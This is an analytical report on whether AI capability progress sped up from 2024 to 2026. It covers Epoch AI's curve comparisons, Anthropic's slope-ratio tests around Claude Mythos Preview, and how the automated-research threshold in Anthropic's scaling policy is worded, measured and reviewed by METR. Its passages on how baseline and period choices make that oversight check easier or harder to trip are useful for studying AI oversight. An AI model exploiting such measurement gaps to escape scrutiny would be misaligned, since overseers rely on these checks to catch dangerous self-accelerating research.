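The report used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the purpose. One index combined several mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to the research-level questions of FrontierMath. The other used WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI estimated both indices in much the same way as the ECI.

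It prepared each series in four ways, mainly to check whether release schedules affected the answer:

- Only models that set a new record when they came out.
- All main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- The record on every day, carried forward until a better model appeared.
- A value for every day on a straight line between one record and the next.

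Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each series. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first result, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Can differ between the two kinds of model, with a jump between them |
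| Piecewise line | A single line or a line with one bend, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), with c ≥ 0 | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising, at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), with c > 0 | Rises by the same percentage each year |
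| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding windows. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how badly the curve predicted later results. It then repeated this, adding one result at a time to the fitted data, until it reached the end of the series. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that every curve started with at least four or five results.

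The error for each window was the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI calculated this error for the next result alone and for all results within three, six, nine and 12 months, having chosen six months as the main horizon in advance.

Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the curve with the smallest average error stayed ahead by dropping one result at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data. If another curve beat that curve in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI also counted it among the best-performing curves.

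### What the comparison found

The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The jump and the two to three times steeper trend described earlier come from this fit. All four ways of preparing the data led to the same main conclusions, so quiet periods and clustered launches are unlikely to have produced them.

However, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on each measure. The report is therefore good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether the pace increased once or kept rising.

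On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* similarly found that one curve fitted the data well from June 2023 to February 2026, although its estimates of how long the tasks take people came from language models. The short record from before reasoning models also makes a change hard to detect. If that record covered one year and six releases, and nine more releases followed over the next 18 months, a test at the 5% significance level would miss a rise from 6 to 14 points a year about 30% of the time, assuming the 2-point noise of the earlier example. The WeirdML result is some evidence that the acceleration wasn't universal, but a real change could easily have gone undetected.

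Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models with reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

### Were the tests really forecasts?

The expanding windows only approximate a forecast made without knowing the future, mainly because Epoch AI chose the reasoning split after seeing what happened. A forecaster in June 2024, at the first ECI cutoff, had no reason to draw a separate line for models that didn't exist yet. Even after OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the forecaster would have needed a second release date to determine a slope, and the next reasoning record on the ECI came with o1 on 17 December.

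That leaves 16 months of data for testing the split, or fewer than three separate six-month periods. Epoch AI had more windows than that, but they overlapped. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's December 2025 record counts in the windows that end with the August, October and November records. If that result was unusually high by luck, it affected all three windows in the same direction.

The scores also came from 2026, so they may include revisions that a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. One of the daily series included more information from the future, because it interpolated between record scores. If the record rises from 150 to 153 over 100 days, the interpolated score on day 50 is 151.5, although nobody has yet seen the model that scores 153. A forecast based on a window ending on day 50 would therefore already use part of the result it is supposed to predict.

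The stability check is less strict than its 5% threshold suggests. With 20 or fewer results, each trial is at least 5% of the total, so one influential model is enough to put another curve on the list. This is a suitably cautious way to judge which curve is best. But dropping one result leaves almost all the data in place, so the check can't show whether the ranking would hold over another two years. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and doesn't present it as a formal test.

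These problems mostly weaken the case for one explanation of why the pace changed. None of them gives much reason to think the pace stayed constant, because several curves without a reasoning split also outperform the single line.

### Did reasoning models cause the change?

Epoch AI's December analysis seems at first to contradict this explanation. Its best estimate of when progress sped up was five months before the first reasoning models came out, and its 90% interval ended before September 2024.

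Some of this mismatch comes from requiring the two lines to meet. If scores jump and also start rising faster, the old and new lines cross before the jump, so fitting joined lines tends to place the bend too early. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. So a change in September 2024 could produce an estimated date in April.

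But non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too. In the same Epoch AI data, their record rose by only 0.3 points in the almost one year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The average of 6 points a year combines these two periods. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, which is only about 1.3 times the rate for non-reasoning models in the second period. This comparison uses endpoints picked after the fact, and GPT-4 may have been unusually strong, making the following year look slow. Still, the two- to threefold ratio depends heavily on including the year after GPT-4.

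One possible reason is that developers were already using more reinforcement learning on models that did not write out long chains of reasoning. Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth since 2024 could come from training models to carry out many steps in a row, with rewards based on the final outcome. Epoch AI also calls the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models imperfect. Within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power when answering, and had them write out their reasoning. These changes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects using capability trends.

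### A temporary gain from reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the faster pace may not last. Kwa and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 could have given a one-time boost from easy improvements, in which case growth would slow once developers had used those up. But they thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate above that of 2019–2024.

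The argument for a temporary gain is mainly about computing power. Reinforcement learning at first used a small share of the training budget, so developers could increase it quickly without spending much more overall. If it starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold each year while the whole budget triples, its share rises to about 11% after two years and 37% after three. In the fourth year it would exceed the entire budget, so its growth has to slow to roughly that of total spending. If progress depends on how fast reinforcement learning grows, progress slows as well.

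In terms of the four shapes, this would be a slope change followed by a second one in the opposite direction. If the pace doubled for two years and then returned to normal, models would stay two years ahead of the old trend, as after a large level shift. Until the second change, the data would look the same as if the faster pace were permanent.

The 2026 results are evidence against an early end to the faster progress. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, a line through the nine ECI records set by reasoning models up to December 2025 rises 13.1 points a year. Extended to 9 June 2026, it predicts a record of 160.7. If progress had returned to the old rate of about 6 points a year in mid-December, the record on 9 June would have been about 157.4. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on that day.

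No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten that score by mid-August, when the line reached 163.0. But a gap of half a point is well within the error of one score, and two months without a record is not unusual. The record was still about 4 points higher than we would expect if progress had returned to the old rate.

Time horizons can't add much to this test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended in May 2026.

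The results so far therefore rule out only the versions of the argument in which the gain had faded by the end of 2025. In the example above, reinforcement learning wouldn't reach its limit until the fourth year. If its rapid growth began in 2024, the slowdown would come in 2027. The slowdown may also be hard to see, because other sources of progress could replace reinforcement learning, including the research by AI systems that METR later assessed at Anthropic.

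## April to June 2026: the jump at Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also published a new test of whether its progress had sped up. The test gave a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend, and most of the increase came from that one model.

Anthropic runs the test for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to judge how dangerous a model is. One threshold in the policy is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automating AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview treats the test as a way to rule this out, because AI can't be accelerating progress if capability isn't speeding up. If capability is speeding up, Anthropic has to investigate the cause separately.

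### Two lines and a ratio

Anthropic fits the AECI to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It takes the best-scoring setting of each Anthropic model and keeps only the models that beat all the earlier ones. It then picks a model where the trend might bend, fits a line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

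*Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes for two of these dates:

| Bend placed at | Old slope, points a year | New slope, points a year | Slope ratio | Models from the bend on | Days from the bend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 | 134 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2 | 61 |

Moving the bend by ten weeks hardly changes the old slope, but it more than doubles the new one. With the later date, the new slope is calculated from only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it can't be calculated without Mythos Preview, and there is no scatter from which to estimate its error. Anthropic later published an interval of about ±3.3 points for Mythos Preview's score. Over the 61 days between the two models, an error of that size changes the slope by about 20 points a year.

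The earlier date is only a little better. If each result has 2 points of noise, as in the earlier worked example, the 95% interval for the new slope runs from about 14 to 44 points a year, which just includes the old slope. Analysts searching for a date usually leave out the last 15% of the series, which here is almost four months, since Anthropic's trend goes back to Claude 3 Opus in early 2024. An analyst who did this couldn't have tested the later bend, because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before the end.

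The figure of 67.4 is also hard to reconcile with the chart in the system card. At that rate, scores would rise 11.3 points in 61 days. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from the chart that the two models are about 8 points apart, though it says this reading may be off. A gap of 8 points would give a slope of 48 and a ratio of about 3.1.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Few other analyses of AI trends include this check, which is a good safeguard against hindsight. The upward bend remained, but Anthropic reports that its size varied significantly with the data and method. Anthropic was least sure about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection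 could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Mythos Preview's score was also less certain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

### Anthropic credits human research

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. Based on these interviews, it concluded that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, although it shared more with external reviewers.

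Anthropic also points out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's own effect on research could show up in the test only through its successors. This is a fair reason not to attribute the jump to Mythos Preview's effect on research, but it also means the test would detect AI-driven acceleration one model generation late.

In a survey, staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

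Finally, staff made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic relied mainly on its own daily use of Mythos Preview, not on any of this, when it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". METR's November 2026 estimate of AI's contribution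 to progress is higher, but it covers a later period.

### Opus 4.7 stays near the old line

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was less capable than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the older trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

In this comparison, the old line rose 13.6 points a year, down from 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card nine days earlier. Todd had heard that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which would inflate every slope by the same factor. If Anthropic corrected this between the two cards, that could explain the lower figure, but it would not change the ratio of the slopes.

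Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio either, because the test includes only models that set a record. This makes the result depend on the order of releases. On scores read from Anthropic's charts, the ratio with the bend at Opus 4.6 is about 3.1. If Anthropic had announced the same two models in the opposite order, with Opus 4.7 on 7 April and Mythos Preview on 16 April, both would have set records and the ratio would have been about 2.1.

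Even so, Opus 4.7 is evidence about the pace of progress. It should have been 4.6 points above the old line if all of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 times as fast since Opus 4.5, or 8.6 points above if they had been improving 4.3 times as fast since Opus 4.6. With a noise of 2 points, the actual result is about 4.5 times as probable under the old pace as under the 1.86-fold acceleration.

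Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. That is plausible, but a smaller model can't rule out an acceleration, for several reasons:

- Some improvements may work only in larger models, or reach smaller ones later. Progress could then speed up at the frontier while the Opus models stay on their old trend.
- Opus 4.7 came too early to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks by then, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 probably came before that.
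- Anthropic did not want Opus 4.7 to match Mythos Preview in every respect. Anthropic had said that it would try new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first of these.
- Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs. In that case, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the trend without the larger model.

### Three readings in May

By May 2026, the jump could still have been a spike, a level shift or a slope change.

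Todd thought the jump might be a fluke, since a single result should have little effect on the best estimate of a trend. If it was, the next large model would be back near the old trend line.

A level shift could have come from a larger model or from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, and guessed that training had taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that the field's long-run trend would predict roughly that amount, so the training run may have been unusually large only for Anthropic. If size did cause a level shift, Opus models would stay on the old line, and the next Mythos model would again be about 5.8 points above it.

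A slope change would make the gap grow. Todd suggested this could happen if models had learned general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors, or if AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He considered both explanations less likely than a fluke or a one-time increase in computing power, but he couldn't rule them out.

The table shows how far above the old line later models would be under each reading, on the dates Anthropic released them. The slope changes apply to models of all sizes.

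| Reading | Opus 4.7, 16 April | Opus 4.8, 28 May | Mythos 5, 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift from a larger model | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 1.86 times the old pace since Opus 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 4.3 times the old pace since Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 15.2 |

The level shift and the smaller slope change give predictions for Mythos 5 that differ by only half a point, because a slope change that began in November would have had little time to add up. The Opus models distinguish the two much better, if an acceleration would affect them too.

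### Revenue, productivity and compute prices

The jump looked smaller when Ramez Naam, a technology author, compared Mythos Preview with models from all developers, where Anthropic had used only its own. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote, but Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got about 161, which Todd describes as on trend. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because both use the same scores. The conversion is rough, because Naam used a Claude model to make it and at least one of the older scores doesn't match the public figure.

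Todd also looked for signs of acceleration outside benchmarks. He likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Part of this increase comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another tenfold. If the faster one starts the year with a tenth of the revenue, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold, and if it starts with half, about 6.8-fold, although neither company has sped up.

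But Anthropic did speed up in early 2026. Its revenue tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve that much demand.

The price of computing power had also risen 30% in four months. It normally falls about 30% a year as chips improve, so it was almost 50% above the old trend. Todd expects prices to rise as AI workers become more valuable, since people would pay more for the chips to run them. However, popular coding products could have raised prices temporarily without any change in the pace of research.

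Revenue and compute prices are weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because both had started rising faster before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. At most, these increases suggest that AI had become more useful since late 2025.

Researcher productivity is more direct evidence about the cause. In February, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times on average. The fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview came from an informal, voluntary staff poll with 130 responses. Todd doubts such figures because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt put the real figure at about 1.6 times, which Todd thinks would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

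There is also disagreement about how much faster progress becomes when researchers are more productive. A simple model is

pace = productivity^e

where both are multiples of their values without AI, and e measures how much progress depends on researchers' work. Anthropic's claim that a doubled pace needs roughly 40-fold productivity implies that e is about 0.19. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies that e is about 0.40. On that estimate, a gain of 5.6-fold would be enough to double the pace.

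Despite this disagreement, both approaches suggest a small effect in April. Anthropic's figures imply that progress was about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI, close to Todd's 1.2. Even with Greenblatt's higher value of e and the average estimate for Opus 4.6 taken at face value, the figure would be only about 1.4. AI assistance therefore probably didn't cause most of the jump. But the two values of e give very different forecasts for later models. With the higher value, the pace would double at a productivity gain just above the one staff already reported, while the lower value would require a much larger gain.

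### The first results after the jump

Todd had named METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, as one of the main measures to watch. Based on Anthropic's index, he expected it to be about six hours for Mythos Preview, equivalent to six months of progress in two months. METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes, up from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. By Todd's conversion, that increase equals between three and four months of progress in two months.

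The 50% horizon was also lower than the largest slope ratio would suggest. *Over eight months of progress in two* had used that ratio to predict 87 hours, while the upper end of METR's interval was 55 hours. However, both estimates are for the weaker early version, which METR tested during a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) puts it at 155.5 on the AECI, against 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic used only 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, but scored all three models on the same ones. The gain of 1.4 points in six weeks is equivalent to 12 points a year and would leave Opus 4.8 about 0.8 points above the old line. An acceleration to 1.86 times the old pace would have put it 5.9 points above that line. Because Opus 4.8 set no record,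 the slope ratios again stayed the same.

This makes an acceleration across all of Anthropic's models unlikely. Opus 4.8 also came out three months after staff began using Mythos Preview, unlike Opus 4.7, but even three months may be too soon for faster research to show up in a finished model.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4) and Mythos Preview 158.9. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace, so Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic described the trend as "simply shifted up" and the result as inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

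The repeated result makes a spike unlikely, unless the two models share a base and some of the same luck. The CUSUM rule from the earlier example would also have raised no alarm until June. With a noise of 2 points, Mythos Preview would have brought the running total to 2.4, the two Opus models would have barely changed it, and Mythos 5 would have brought it to 4.7, above the alarm level of 4.

A level shift fits all four models best. The evidence rules out a continued pace of 4.3 times the old one, which would have put Mythos 5 more than 9 points above its actual score. But Anthropic's conclusion is too strong, because the evidence doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration that affects only its largest models. If their pace had doubled after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.6, well inside its interval. The gap between the doubled pace and the old one would grow to about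 7 points by early October, when a new Mythos model could have shown the difference much more clearly.

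## Mid-2026: a threshold of twice the earlier pace, set in advance

Anthropic's slope ratios in April 2026 ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where it placed the bend, so whether its pace had doubled depended on a choice it made after seeing the results. A definition that fixes such choices in advance would avoid this problem.

AI Impacts, a research group, had earlier measured the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate, and it called a jump substantial if the gain would have taken at least ten years. In 2020 it reported ten events in the history of technology, including the first nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure. Claude Mythos Preview is about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, far short of the ten-year minimum. The measure could also miss a lasting doubling of the pace if the gains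 came in small steps, because no single release would stand out.

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching economic singularity, in which computers take over more and more of production and growth keeps accelerating. If one were near, for example, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be taking a rising share of income. Most tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The tests can't show whether AI research has sped up recently, because economy-wide figures would change only after businesses put the resulting models to work.

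Anthropic's threshold is lower than either of these, and a developer could cross it within months.

### How Anthropic worded the threshold

There are two ways to cross the automated research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

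- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such contributions.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

If the threshold is crossed and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has committed to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

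A doubled rate means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic has changed the comparison several times:

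| Version | What has to double | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Growth in effective training compute of the world's most capable model | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | "AI progress" | 2018–2024 |
| April 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | That rate and the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions |

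In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the baseline was about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant roughly 1,000-fold a year. The 81-fold year in the newer example would have been only about 1.2 times the baseline pace.

Anthropic explained that readers could have taken the February 2026 wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much easier target than doubling progress in capabilities. The April version ruled out that reading, but it also replaced a fixed period with a rate that nobody can observe.

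The July revision covers the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose progress used to run at 14 points a year and would now run at 7 without AI, because other sources of improvement have weakened, but AI keeps it at 14. Under the April wording, progress is twice the rate expected without AI, so the first condition holds. Under the July wording, Anthropic must also compare it with the earlier 14 points, which gives a ratio of 1. Anthropic reasoned that the slowdown in other factors might continue to offset AI's contribution, giving little reason to expect the trend to accelerate.

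That seems reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But the change made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, only a week after the change took effect. The April version took effect five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff see results first, so outsiders can't tell whether they already knew what the result would be under each wording.

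### What an analyst still has to choose

The July policy settles few of the choices that an analyst should fix in advance.

It requires the baseline to cover at least three model generations, but doesn't define a generation. If every numbered Opus release counts, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 make three generations in less than five months. If only whole numbers count, three generations take more than two years, from Claude 3 in March 2024 to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

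Short generations make the threshold too high, because Anthropic has to double the fastest rate it has seen. In the earlier example, progress is a steady 14 points a year, with noise of 2 points and a release every two months. The slope of a line fitted through three releases then has a standard error of 8.5 points a year. Two years of data contain four separate groups of three releases, and the fastest group would rise at about 23 points a year on average. That would put the threshold at about 45 points a year instead of 28. Picking out the steepest stretch of a chart can make steady progress look like an acceleration, but using that stretch as the baseline can hide a real one.

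The minimum of three generations applies only to the baseline. The policy doesn't say how long the doubled pace has to last, although Anthropic's system cards describe the test as a "sustained" doubling. The length of the period matters for a level shift. If scores rise at a steady 13.6 points a year except for a single jump of 5.8 points, the average rate over a three-month period that includes the jump is 2.7 times the old one. The ratio is 2 over five months, 1.4 over a year and 1.2 over two years. Unless analysts fix the length of the period, the same jump can meet the threshold or miss it.

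The policy also refers to progress in AI without specifying whose models count. The 2025 version tracked the world's most capable model, while Anthropic's AECI test tracks the company's own models, which may only be catching up with rivals. The policy doesn't name an index either, and its example uses effective compute, which has no fixed conversion to AECI points.

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to cross the threshold based on a forecast. This helps give early warning, since measured progress lags behind the research that causes it. But the policy sets no time limit for the forecast or required level of confidence, so two people who both put the chance of a doubling at 40% could disagree about whether Anthropic "expects" one.

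People could also disagree about whether measured progress has doubled, because the policy doesn't specify whether the best estimate has to reach twice the earlier pace or whether a reasonable chance of a doubling is enough. Suppose scores across six releases over ten months rise at 26 points a year, against a baseline known to be exactly 14. The ratio is 1.86, but with the noise in the example, its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.3.

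### The same pace against five baselines

Epoch AI's figures, which come from its December 2025 and September 2026 data, show how much the baseline matters. Suppose its index were now rising at 20 points a year:

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio at 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models without long reasoning, whole period | 6 | 3.3 |
| Frontier records before April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Models without long reasoning, February 2024 to February 2025 | 11 | 1.8 |
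| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Frontier records after April 2024 | 15.5 | 1.3 |

The pace is the same in every row, but it passes the threshold with the two slowest baselines and fails with the other three.

A fixed 2018–2024 baseline would have made the 2024 speedup look almost like a doubling by itself, although few people think AI was doing much AI research then. The July wording mostly avoids this problem by requiring a comparison with the fastest earlier rate. The threshold then depends on when AI's contribution became "significant". If that happened in late 2025, the baseline includes the first year of reasoning models, and a doubling on Epoch AI's index requires roughly 28 points a year. If it happened in 2024, the baseline ends before most of the speedup, and 17 points a year might be enough.

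A baseline that starts too late is also risky. If AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, the baseline includes part of the effect that Anthropic wants to detect, which lowers the ratio. For example, with a pre-AI rate of 12 and a current rate of 25, the ratio is 2.1, but if AI had already raised the measured baseline to 14, the ratio would be 1.8.

### From "not yet" to "imminently"

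In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In its August risk report, it reached the same conclusion about its models as of 15 July, but with less confidence than before. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic had not yet seen "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic later said it was less confident because its most concrete research tests had become too easy for the models and because it was seeing early signs of a possible acceleration.

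In its review of the previous report, from February, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that a small staff survey provided little evidence for this. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research was fully automated, and asked for indicators that would show a change sooner.

By August, Anthropic had also reported on a new test, CoBench, which gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and no model it had released by the start of September had reached that level. Anthropic also tracks the overall speed of its research, but it removed many of the leading indicators from the public report because it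 considered them too sensitive.

The report's conclusion about these indicators depends on the July revision. Anthropic wrote that internal use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but that there were no clear signs of a dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. This resembles the case the July revision excluded. Under the April wording, Anthropic would have had to estimate how fast progress would be without AI, and an estimate of half the current rate would have met the first condition.

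The next AECI scores came on 1 September, with Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and Mythos 5 at 159.5. That is a gain of 2.5 points in 12 weeks, or 11 points a year. Mythos 5 had scored 161.3 in June, before Anthropic refitted the index, and comparing the new model's score with that figure would have given a pace of only 3 points a year.

Together with the 2.4 points between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in the June data, this gain brings the improvement in Anthropic's largest models to 4.9 points in the 21 weeks since 7 April. The expected improvement was 5.5 points at the old pace and 11 points at double that pace. With noise of 2 points per model, the result is about nine times as probable under the old pace as under the doubled one. This is evidence that Mythos Preview did not start a lasting doubling of the pace on this index, and it is much stronger than the evidence from Mythos 5 in June.

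Anthropic again concluded that the jump had been a one-time upward move, which is a level shift. This conflicts with its statement in the same system card that it saw no "further slope change from what we already observed for Claude Mythos Preview", which implies that the slope had already changed.

The index's error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the middle 95% of the scores. For Mythos 5.1, the interval runs from 158.2 to 169.0. If a score behaves like an average of independent benchmark results, leaving out only a fifth of them makes the interval about half as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. As with time horizons, this is less of a problem for comparisons between models.

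Three weeks later, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research. It again reported no sustained doubling due to AI, and said external testing was consistent with this. METR had tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, and had asked whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. But METR (2026) stated that it had not designed this work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its findings support Anthropic's general assessment more than the specific claim of no sustained doubling.

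METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and was based on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic had concluded that it did not observe a doubling, which is compatible with METR's view that there might have been one. They differ partly on how much evidence should trigger a warning, which the policy does not specify.

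Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the confidential evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based mainly on METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra gives the baseline as the 12 months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. Both periods include the faster progress after the 2024 bend, so neither makes a doubling easy to reach.

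Cotra also calculated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Part of that progress comes from computing power, which the calculation assumes doesn't speed up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that figure. New ideas would also run out faster, so sustaining the doubled pace would take a larger speedup, perhaps ten times.

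Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times. In the simple model from April, where pace equals productivity raised to a power, Cotra's figure of ten implies a power of 0.30. A 12-fold gain would then make progress 2.1 times as fast as without AI. Progress would be 1.6 times as fast with the power of 0.19 that Anthropic's April figures imply, and 2.7 times as fast with Greenblatt's 0.40. So even if the staff are right about their productivity, this comparison alone can't show whether Anthropic has met the condition.

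Anthropic's public position had also moved by then. Cotra quotes its filing for a public share offering, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so a firm forecast of an imminent doubling caused by AI would be enough to cross the threshold, but "may" is weaker than a firm forecast.

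## November 2026: METR's estimate from inside Anthropic and the rival explanations

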